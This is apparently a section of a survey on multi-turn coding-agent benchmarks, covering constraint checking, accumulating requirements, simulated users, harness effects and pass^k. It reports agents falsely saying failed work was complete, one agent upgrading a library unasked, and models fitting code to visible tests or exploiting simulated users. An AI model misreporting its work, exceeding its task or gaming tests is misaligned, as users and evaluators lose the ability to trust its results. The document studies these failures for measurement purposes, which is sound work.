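A deterministic check is enough for many constraints. MultiCodeIF uses rules to check 16 of its 27 constraint types, including naming, indentation and the use of a required library. A script can check a naming rule as easily after the tenth request as after the first, and the benchmarks in the next section rerun accumulated tests over many rounds.

Other constraints need a model judge, which adds errors of its own. Wen and colleagues compared their automatic checks with human judgments on a sample of 600 items:

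- Scripts agreed with people on 92.1% of the constraints they checked.
- Judge agents agreed with people on 92.4% of the constraints they checked.
- Judge agents agreed with people on 85.5% of the functional requirements.

The judges were as accurate as the scripts on constraints, even though the scripts handled the more clear-cut ones. A language model wrote the scripts, and a deterministic check can be consistently wrong. On functional requirements, the two human annotators initially agreed only 85% of the time, so much of the disagreement may come from unclear requirements.

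When a score requires every constraint to pass, small checker errors can lower it a lot. Suppose each turn has 13 constraints and a checker wrongly fails 5% of the constraints that a model has met. If the errors are independent, only about half of the turns that meet every constraint would get full marks. Some of the models in MTAC-IFBench may therefore have had more perfect turns than their scores suggest.

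Gorinova and colleagues recommend replacing tests derived from a single fix with checks that allow several designs, such as tests of general properties of the output or comparisons with alternative implementations. Gorinova and colleagues also want benchmarks to declare which parts of a reference solution are required and which are incidental. Both ideas work with deterministic checking. But one example they praise uses tests written by agents, and SpecGuardBench suggests that such tests may copy the reference too closely. Running the tests on several correct programs first would catch some of these mistakes.

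### How far the argument goes

Single-turn tests miss constraints that have to last or that change during a session. Gemini's decline in later turns and the difficulty models had with replaced rules would not show up in a test with one request. A single prompt can still test unstated constraints that the surrounding code makes clear. Most of the errors in SWE-bench scores come from tests that fit one developer's change too closely or cover too little else, rather than from deterministic checking, and those tests would be just as flawed in a multi-turn evaluation.

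The hardest case in the first premise is an unstated constraint that the agent has to infer from the code early on and that still applies many requests later. None of these four benchmarks tests that combination. FrontierCode has unstated constraints, but the agent gets only one request. MTAC-IFBench includes many requests and states every rule.

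## What changes when requirements keep arriving and the agent must build on its own code?

When a user keeps making requests, the agent builds on its own earlier code, so a poor early decision can cause a failure several requests later. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine models on long chains of requests. The best model passed 56.8% of the individual steps but completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of its runs. Part of that difference arises because succeeding eight times in a row is harder than succeeding once. Current benchmarks don't fully separate this effect from the damage agents do to their own code.

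### A flaw that passes three rounds

Under pass@k and Seq@K, an agent gets several tries at one fixed goal and needs to succeed only once. With a series of requests, the goal changes each round, and the agent has to keep earlier features working while it adds new ones.

Suppose a user asks for an expense tracker in four rounds:

1. Record expenses and print their total to the nearest cent.
2. Add categories.
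3. Import expenses from a bank's file.
4. Warn the user if the imported expenses don't add up to the total on the bank statement.

The agent stores amounts as floating-point numbers, a common format that can't represent most amounts in cents exactly. In Python, 0.10 + 0.20 gives 0.30000000000000004. The first three rounds pass because the program rounds its totals before printing them. In round four, the program compares the unrounded sum with 0.30, so it warns the user about a correct statement.

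The agent could easily have stored amounts as whole cents in round one. Switching to cents in round four means changing the storage, the category totals and the import. The agent could instead make the comparison ignore tiny differences, which would pass round four but leave the flaw in place for the next calculation that must be exact.

Now suppose an evaluator starts round four from a reference program that already stores cents. The agent then needs only one line to meet the request, and it passes. Its choice in round one doesn't affect the score, so this kind of test can't measure whether the agent writes code that is easy to extend.

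### The same requests from two starting points

*EvoCode-Bench* tests agents both ways. It has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. Each round's tests check every requirement still in force. Every task includes at least one request that corrects earlier behavior and at least one that overturns it, and the tests then check for the new behavior. The tests check only what the program does, so the agent can choose how to design the code.

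In one 15-round task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing data. Round 5 changes how the tool calculates and stores checksums, and round 10 renames the field that holds them. Round 15 asks for a different hash in the tool's snapshots and one new way to transform data. To pass round 15, the agent must make this seemingly small edit without breaking the checksums or anything else it has built.

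The single-round score, SR, starts every round from reference code that completes all the earlier rounds. The agent gets one attempt:

SR = rounds passed / all rounds

For the multi-round score, MT@4, the agent keeps its own code and conversation from round to round. It makes four separate runs at each task, and each run ends at its first failed round. For a task with N rounds, the score is:

(1/N) × Σ max(r_1i, r_2i, r_3i, r_4i), for i from 1 to N

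Here r_ai is 1 if run a passes round i, and 0 if it fails that round or never reaches it. Because every run stops at its first failure, a task's score is the number of rounds its best run passes, divided by N. If four runs at an eight-round task pass 2, 5, 3 and 0 rounds, the task scores 5/8, or 62.5%. MT@4 is the average of these scores over all tasks.

The table shows results for seven of the 13 agents, as percentages. A task counts as completed if at least one of the four runs passes every round.

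| Agent | SR | MT@4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 57.3 | 29.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 44.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 |

SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for 12 of the 13 agents, even though MT@4 takes the best of four runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SR but came third on MT@4. This change in rank reflects small differences, since Opus 4.6 passed only about five more rounds than Opus 4.7 on the single-round test and completed nine tasks to Opus 4.7's 11.

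### How much of the gap comes from the agent's own code?

A large gap between SR and MT@4 doesn't by itself show that an agent's code deteriorated. If an agent's code were always as good as the reference and it had a 75% chance of passing any round, it would pass an average of 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁸ = 2.7 rounds, or 34%, in a single run of an eight-round task.

MT@4 depends on whether the four runs fail at the same round. If they always do, it stays at 34%. If their failures are independent, it rises to about 70%. The three leading agents, with SRs of 74 to 79%, have MT@4 scores of 44 to 54%. An agent could score in that range even if the code it inherited were flawless.

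*EvoCode-Bench* also reports that 57% of the failed rounds in multi-round runs were solvable from reference code, and attributes much of the decline to the state of the agents' code. But the 57% is a share of 21,234 failed rounds from only 3,657 logged runs. Each run stops at its first failure, so the agents must never have tried more than four fifths of those rounds. For example, an agent that fails round 2 of a 15-round task is counted as failing 14 rounds.

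The early rounds also matter more than the paper's emphasis on accumulated damage suggests. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, and the average pass rates over the first five were 46.7%, 36.4%, 26.9%, 22.8% and 21.3%. In more than half of the agent-task pairs, none of the four runs passed round one, when the agent had no earlier code of its own. Among pairs that passed a round, the shares that passed the next were 78%, 74%, 85% and 93%. These shares don't prove that the code stayed sound, since the pairs still passing in later rounds are mostly strong agents on easier tasks.

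The failures are more direct evidence of damage. Regressions made up 35% of the leading agents' 17 failures at round two. Across all agents, 15% of failures on requests that overturned earlier behavior came from code that still worked the old way. Missed requirements were much more common overall, accounting for 87 to 90% of failures in the strongest, middle and weakest groups of agents.

A fairer comparison would use only the rounds that an agent reached and give it the same number of attempts starting from its own code as from the reference.

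### When the agent continues after a failure

*Multi-step SWE* continues after a failed step, so it still tests the later ones. It has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes a Lua 5.1 interpreter in Java, then upgrades it release by release to Lua 5.5. Most of the tests for a later step also check that earlier behavior still works.

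Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Unfixed bugs from earlier steps probably explain some of the difference. But a weak model on a hard task would also fail several steps in a row, even if it started each one from correct code. Zeng and colleagues plan to add a version that starts each step from reference code, which would help separate the two explanations.

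If Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete about 1% of eight-step tasks. It actually completed 18.5% of its runs, so the steps it passed were concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread evenly across them.

Agents often didn't know that they had failed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so most agents had time to check further. In a Seq@K run, the agent would learn about the failure before its next attempt, but here it moves on to a new request with the fault still in its code.

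Zeng and colleagues found that agents often checked their work only against the tests they could see or tests they had written themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test on a task about web page layout, but it had misunderstood the rules for one kind of element. The visible tests checked that element twice, and the hidden tests checked it 22 times.

Some damage was avoidable. In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In a different run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and undid it.

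### Does the code get harder to extend?

An agent can write code that passes the current tests but makes later requirements harder to implement. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark of 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent sees its existing code and a new specification, but not the tests or its earlier conversation.

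In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into the core of the program has to rework that core twice, while one that keeps each language separate can just add the new languages.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the tendency to keep adding branches to functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every "if" or loop. Each function gets a weight:

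mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200 = 0.80. Splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero, even if the total number of branches stayed the same.

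The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable only to use it once.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code also scored worse on both measures than human code from 473 Python projects. Its erosion averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the human code, and its verbosity averaged 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion rose about five times as much per checkpoint in the agents' code as per commit in the human projects. This last comparison is less fair because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large one.

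No model completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Its score rises to 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints are excluded, so in nearly half of the cases where its new work passed, it failed at least one earlier test. Those failures could be regressions or mistakes that the agent never fixed.

It isn't clear that erosion and verbosity caused these failures. Orlanski and colleagues also ran three models with a prompt that listed bad coding habits to avoid.

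| Model | Erosion, usual prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Checkpoints passed, usual prompt (%) | Checkpoints passed, quality prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

The prompt made the code much cleaner by both measures, but none of the models passed more checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 passed 18 instead of 29. If erosion were the main obstacle to extending a program, cutting it by more than half should have helped. The instructions may have made the model follow the specification less closely, or the benefits of cleaner code may take more than three to eight checkpoints to appear. Until someone shows such a benefit, it is better to treat erosion as a measure of how the code looks to a maintainer than as a predictor of future failures.

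### How many turns does an agent survive?

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many requests an agent can handle before it fails. The agent first builds a web server that stores and retrieves data, then gets up to 100 change requests. Each request combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. A program generates the changes and all the tests, and checks the server only from outside.

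Seven open-weight models each attempted 20 of these projects. Without feedback from the tests, the best combination of model and harness lasted an average of only 6.2 turns. The most common mistakes included accepting empty values in fields that the instructions required to be non-empty. The agent could have reread those instructions, which stayed in the project folder throughout.

Results improved when the agent could see its test failures and retry each turn up to twice. GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness went from 4.5 turns to 57.0.

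Counts like these exaggerate differences in reliability. If an agent has the same chance q of passing every turn, and there is no limit on the number of turns, it will survive an average of:

q / (1 − q) turns

An average of 4.5 turns passed before the first failure corresponds to a pass rate of about 82% per turn. If the five changes in a turn fail independently, the pass rate is about 96% per change, which sounds much better than failing within five turns. An average of 57 turns corresponds to about 98.8% per turn, after allowing for the limit on turns. Raising the pass rate per turn from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the expected number of turns, from 49 to 99.

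The constant pass rate is an assumption, though it fitted the 20-request chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* well. The exaggeration may be appropriate for users, since someone who makes dozens of requests a day will notice whether failures come every 50 turns or every 100.

### Work that the agent leaves to the user

In practice, users point out a fault and continue rather than abandon the project. *SWE-Together* (2026) therefore reports how many corrective messages the user had to send, as well as whether the final code is correct. It reconstructs real coding sessions and uses a language model to play the user. This simulated user has the same goals as the original person and comments when the agent's work requires it.

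Two agents that finish with working code get the same pass rate, even if one needed a single correction and the other needed six. Counting corrections shows this difference. In the tests, stronger agents generally completed more sessions successfully and needed fewer corrections.

The number of user messages is still a rough measure of effort. A message that says "that's still broken" takes seconds to write, while one that diagnoses a bug may take half an hour, but each counts as one message. A low count could also mean that the simulated user missed a problem, so it needs to appear beside the success rate.

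Users and colleagues also have to supply the initial requirements. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places an agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues and gives it a short handover note. The agent has to find out what to build by asking colleagues and reading the company's records, which sometimes conflict. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different software project. Unlike the tasks above, each assignment is one large piece of work with its requirements scattered among several people.

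According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests that the new code was supposed to make pass, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, while none of the other nine models completed more than one. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines on average.

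On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it didn't always follow up when colleagues asked it to wait. Cornelißen reports 450 such requests, and after 153 of them it never asked again.

Agents also failed for reasons other than missing information. Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, and they still left most assignments unfinished. Their share of tests passed rose by about 16 points, but they completed no more assignments than before. With only eight completions for one model and one for the other, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. As in *Multi-step SWE*, the agents' own reports were unreliable, and 31% of the requirements that Opus reported as complete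 failed their tests.

### Counting rounds or whole tasks

Suppose agent A passes the first seven rounds of every eight-round task and always fails the last. Agent B completes half of its tasks and fails the first round of the rest, which ends those runs. A passes 87.5% of rounds but completes no tasks, while B scores 50% on both measures. A user who can fix the last fault by hand might prefer A, but should choose B if they need a finished program without reading the code.

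Real models can show a milder version of this difference. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 completed nearly as many runs as Claude Opus 5.5 (17.8% compared with 18.5%), but its pass rate on individual steps was almost eight percentage points lower.

The result also depends on what happens after a failure.

| Benchmark | Length | After a failed round | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoCode-Bench* | 5–15 rounds | The run ends | Share of rounds passed by the best of four runs |
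| *StaminaBench* | Up to 101 turns | Retries if allowed, then the run ends | Turns passed |
| *SlopCodeBench* | 3–8 checkpoints | The agent continues | Share of checkpoints where all tests pass |
| *Multi-step SWE* | 5–15 steps | The agent continues | Share of runs where every step passes |

Stopping at the first failure makes sense because once a program is broken, the next round tests the agent on repairing old faults as well as on handling the new request. But stopping also makes the score depend heavily on when the failure happens. An agent that misses one small requirement in the first round gets zero for the whole task, as if it had written nothing, while the same mistake in the last round lowers its score only slightly.

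Continuing doesn't fully solve this, because when tests accumulate, one unrepaired fault can lower the score in every later round. *SlopCodeBench* partly avoids the problem by also reporting a score that excludes the earlier tests. Under that score, a working new feature can earn credit despite an old fault, though a fault deep in the program can still break the new feature too.

Long tasks are expensive, so these benchmarks have few of them. The multi-round runs in *EvoCode-Bench* used 24.4 billion tokens for 13 agents on 26 tasks. Sobal and colleagues estimate that testing GPT-5.5 in a single harness would cost about $22,700, and they left out closed models for that reason. Even with 69 tasks and four runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Multi-step SWE* runs from 11.6 to 25.7% and overlaps those of four of the other eight models. *StaminaBench* can generate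 any number of new projects at almost no cost, but the evaluator still has to pay to run an agent on them.

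## How much of a multi-turn score comes from the feedback and tools around the model?

Changing the feedback can double a model's score, and changing the harness can move it by more than 20 points. All the replacements for pass@k share this weakness, because a score that depends on feedback also measures whoever gives the feedback. Seq@K scores varied with the feedback mode, and PAIR-Bench controls its hints for the same reason.

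### Nine kinds of feedback on the same problems

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench, with up to ten revisions of each program. They combined three sources of feedback:

- Compiler messages, which every model received.
- Test results, from none of the tests, some of them or all of them.
- Comments in ordinary language, from nobody, a simulated novice or a simulated expert.

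These choices give nine combinations. GPT-4o wrote all the comments. In the novice role, it mostly put the compiler and test output into words. In the expert role, it compared the program with a correct solution and explained what to change.

The table shows the percentage of problems that seven of the models solved.

| Model | First attempt | All tests | All tests, novice | Expert, no tests | All tests, expert |
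|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0 | 63.8 | 68.1 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 32.0 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

Expert comments reverse the ranking of the three OpenAI models. GPT-4o has the best first attempts of the 17 models in the main results, but it ranks seventh when models receive expert comments without test results. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gained only 2 points from seeing all the test results and 48 from the expert's comments. It ranks above GPT-4o with expert comments alone, but an evaluator who used only test results would conclude that it can hardly revise its work.

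Adding more feedback sometimes lowered the score. Qwen1.5 32B solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments but only 57.1% when it also saw the test results. Han and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with complex feedback. Compiler messages alone barely changed scores, probably because most of the programs already compiled.

With up to ten revisions and comments from an expert who knew the solution, all 17 models solved more problems than GPT-4o did on its first attempt without help. Even CodeLlama 7B reached 61.7%, compared with GPT-4o's 50.8%. But when GPT-4o also had the expert's help, it led CodeLlama 7B by about 21 points.

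Training can also suit a model to one kind of feedback. ReflectionCoder 6.7B is a version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B trained to revise code using all the test results and novice comments. It scored higher than the original model with that feedback (50.4% vs. 48.2%) but lower when only the expert commented (79.1% vs. 82.8%).

### A cheaper version with recorded conversations

Live comments require a call to GPT-4o after every failure, so Han and colleagues built a static version, ConvCodeBench, from recorded conversations between CodeLlama 7B and GPT-4o. They chose CodeLlama because a weak model leaves many errors to fix. At each turn, the model being tested is given CodeLlama's program and GPT-4o's comment on it, then writes the next version. The evaluator pays for no new comments and can run all the turns in parallel.

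The static and live rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.99, depending on the feedback. The static version therefore separates strong models from weak ones well, but it can get the order of the top models wrong. With all the tests and expert comments, the static version ranked GPT-4o first of the three OpenAI models, at 84.7%, and GPT-4 last, at 83.1%. The live version put GPT-4 ahead by 6 points.

The static version, ConvCodeBench, also measures something different, because the model repairs another model's code instead of dealing with its own earlier mistakes. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, call an evaluation interactive only if the system's earlier behavior affects what it encounters later. By that definition, ConvCodeBench isn't interactive, even though it has many turns.

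### When the person commenting knows the answer

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the simulated user and saw the full problem description and a correct solution. The coding model saw a one-sentence summary of the problem, its own latest program and the user's latest comment, and had five steps to solve the problem. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed by the ten models. ClassEval, unlike the other two problem sets, asks for whole Python classes.

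| What the model received | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Summary and its own critiques | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Summary and a sentence from the user | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Summary and a paragraph from the user | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Summary and comments on specific code | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Summary and a reworded request | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

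On LiveCodeBench, a paragraph from the user restored most of what the summary had removed. The models did worse with a reworded request than with their own critiques. Rewording worked better on the older problem sets, perhaps because some models had been trained on those problems and recognized them.

On APPS, the models scored much higher with comments on specific code than with the full description. The simulated user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, must have supplied more than the missing details, or the extra attempts must have helped. Pan and colleagues suggest that the user also gave general programming guidance. To the extent that it did, the score measures Claude's ability as well as the coding model's.

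*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses an "interviewer" model in a similar way. Its 55 tasks involve building small machine-learning programs. Each task has several requirements, and a requirement counts only if the program also meets the ones it depends on. The interviewer sees a reference solution and gives hints about the requirements the program failed.

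Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that models can recover from failures in static tests when they get targeted feedback, and that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" them. The measured gains were more modest than that wording suggests. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, o4-mini rose from 50.6% to 58.9% of requirements met, and GPT-4o-mini from 46.8% to 54.0%. But o3-mini gained only about a point, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 55.0% to 45.6% when it received the hints. Experts had rated a sample of the hints 4.32 out of 5 on average, so bad hints are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

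Most models gained little when the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted as the interviewer. Changing a benchmark's interviewer could therefore make models appear better or worse at revising even if the models themselves hadn't changed. The study also did not compare the results with extra attempts without hints, so some of the gains may come from trying again.

### Feedback that gives away the test

When feedback shows a model the expected outputs, the model can exploit them by returning them directly or, less obviously, by adjusting its code to fit them. Suppose a function must calculate a delivery charge, and three tests check parcels of 1, 3 and 10 kg. After three failures, the model may have seen the correct charge for all three weights. It can then adjust its formula until those three charges are right and still get the charge for a 2 kg parcel wrong.

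An evaluator can check whether a model has fitted its program to the tests it was shown by splitting the tests at random, showing the model results from one half and scoring it on the other. A much higher pass rate on the shown half suggests that it has.

In ConvCodeWorld, GPT-4 solved 60.3% of the problems when it saw results from some of the tests and 70.5% when it saw results from all of them. The 10-point difference could come from better information about real faults or from fitting the program to the tests. Without separate hidden tests, we can't tell how much each contributed.

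Hidden tests don't help when a comment gives away the solution. If an expert explains the right algorithm, the program will pass tests the model has never seen, but the expert will have solved much of the problem. In a study by Rontogiannis and colleagues, one hint named the function o3-mini should call, the dataset it should load and the configuration it should use, "as shown in the reference solution". Models improved most on requirements like this, which involved datasets or the software environment. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific hints may reveal solutions.

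Han and colleagues checked that their expert's comments did not leak the reference code, but a comment can describe an algorithm without quoting any code. Repeating the test with a commenter who hasn't seen the solution would be more informative. Yen and colleagues did this on one benchmark and found that the critiques were no better than retrying alone.

Xuan and colleagues point out that a system can also learn the habits of a predictable simulated user or find shortcuts in the test environment. They recommend keeping some environments private, refreshing the tasks and auditing runs that look suspiciously efficient, but they don't test these measures in the paper.

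### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

A simulated user may be more patient, consistent or forthcoming than a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

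The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely showed real frustration. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a separate study of retail customer service, found that switching the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 points.

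Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, and the human customers in their study were paid to play a role. Evidence from real coding sessions shows that simulated users can make an agent's job easier or harder.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) rebuilt 89 recorded sessions and compared several simulated users on them. A simulator given only a list of the user's goals made requests earlier than the real user had in 77.5% of its runs, which gives the agent information too soon. A simulator playing a terse colleague asked for extra work in 70.2% of its runs, which makes the session longer.

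The simulator from *SWE-Together*, which follows a script based on the real user's messages, was too passive. When the new agent did something the script hadn't anticipated, the simulator mostly accepted it or told the agent to continue. It gave at least one such reply in 96.1% of its runs. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back on the agent's work in nearly half of turns.

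Kim and colleagues also ran each session with two versions of the same agent, one told to avoid the actions that had annoyed the real user and the other told to repeat them. A good simulated user should lead to better scores for the first. With the three existing simulator designs, the first agent won 51 to 56% of the comparisons, which is not significantly better than chance. With their own simulator, it won 66.3%. That simulator still had faults, including requests for extra work in 52.2% of its runs.

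Two studies are more favorable to simulated users. *SWE-Together* showed annotators pairs of sessions and asked which one had the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. But a passive reply such as "ok, continue" can look human and still fail to point out a fault in the program.

In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), simulated follow-up messages fully matched the real developer's requirements in 59.7% of cases and at least partly matched them in 89.5%. These figures cover only the 171 of 210 cases in which both the developer and the simulator made a substantive request, so they exclude cases where only one of them did.

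*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can take over some of the agent's work. The researchers tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people made apps, games and other products with an agent. In one session, the real user complained that an overlay was "just like not updating", while one simulator named the faulty function calls and the file to fix. That simulator's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages.

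They also checked whether each simulator ranked nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The best simulator had a rank agreement (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, which means it put about six of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator that scored highest overall for resembling real users had a τ of only 0.44, or about ten pairs in the wrong order. A realistic simulated user may therefore still be a poor way to compare agents.

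Testing every agent with people would be expensive, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with the agents to see whether the ranking holds.

### The harness effect

The harness affects scores even when no user is involved, because it controls which tools the model has, how much of an error message the model sees and when the model tries again. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, five of which follow.

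| Harness | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8 ± 1.6 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 ± 2.6 |
| Droid | 69.9 ± 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 58.0 ± 2.9 |

The top and bottom entries use the same model but score 21.8 points apart, and Gorinova and colleagues note that such differences are comparable to those between model generations. The margins of error are far too small to explain the gap. However, these are leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, so the teams may have used different reasoning settings or token budgets, and some may have tuned their harness to this benchmark. The gap shows how much everything around the model can affect the score, but not which harness would work best on someone's own project.

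Evaluators probably can't correct for a harness by subtracting a fixed number of points from every model's score, because developers may train a model with particular tools, which then help it more than they help other models. Running two models in the same harness removes an obvious difference but may still favor one of them. Repeating the comparison in a second harness shows whether the same model still scores higher.

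Even the same model in the same harness can score differently on different machines. Gorinova and colleagues cite the company AI21's analysis of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, in which the pass rate varied with the random seed and the computing resources given to each run.

### What to report with a score

Xuan and colleagues argue that a score means little without the protocol that produced it. They ask evaluators to state which tools and information the system had, how many retries it was allowed, what carried over between attempts, how any simulated user behaved and when the run stopped. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset. For a coding benchmark, the result might look like this invented example:

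| Condition | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Feedback | After each failure, GPT-4o wrote one paragraph. It had seen the test results but not the reference solution. |
| Test access | The model saw results from three tests. Seven others decided the score. |
| Retries | The model had up to five attempts and stopped when the three visible tests passed. The last program counted. |
| Reset | Files carried over between attempts. Installed packages did not. |
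| History | The model saw its latest program and the latest comment. |
| Harness | OpenHands, with its version number, the tools available, the reasoning setting and a limit of 200,000 tokens per task. |

Changing any row could change the score, so two results with the same label, such as Seq@5, are comparable only if every row matches. The report should also include the exact prompts for any model that wrote feedback or played a user, since a phrase like "expert feedback" could mean anything from a vague hint to a full explanation of the solution.

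Gorinova and colleagues also recommend that each submission include at least one test that changes something other than the model. For a benchmark with feedback, that test could replace the comments with the bare notice of failure that Yen and colleagues used in their tests, which would show how much the comments contributed.

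## How often does an agent succeed every time, and at what cost?

Agents succeed every time on far fewer tasks than their average scores suggest. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. It succeeded in 66.5% of its runs but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries. Pass^k measures this consistency by requiring all k tries to succeed, which corrects the optimism of pass@k, where one success is enough. But pass^k still assumes independent runs from a clean start, so it doesn't measure how well an agent uses feedback.

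### All k runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass-hat-k") for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a shop's or airline's rules. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required. One success in eight tries is not much use when an agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly thousands of times.

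If an agent has probability p of completing a task, its pass^k for that task is p^k. With c successes in n runs, the estimate is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten. There are C(10, 8) = 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Pass@8 for the same ten runs is 100%, because every group of eight contains at least one success.

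The 2.2% estimate is far below 0.8^8, which is 16.8%. As with pass@k, the counting formula is right on average but can be far off in a single case. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. A pass^8 estimate from ten runs of one task is therefore very noisy, and useful only when averaged over many tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the true success rate p is 0.8, that estimate would average about 29% here instead of 16.8%.

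### The same average, different failures

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same few. Both agents in this invented example succeed in 80% of their runs.

| Where the failures are | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, with an 80% chance on every task | 80% | Over 99.9% | 16.8% |
| Concentrated, with a fifth of tasks always failing | 80% | 80% | 80% |

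Someone with a good test suite might prefer the first agent, because a retry will usually fix a failure, while someone who can't check the results might prefer the second and use it only on tasks it can do.

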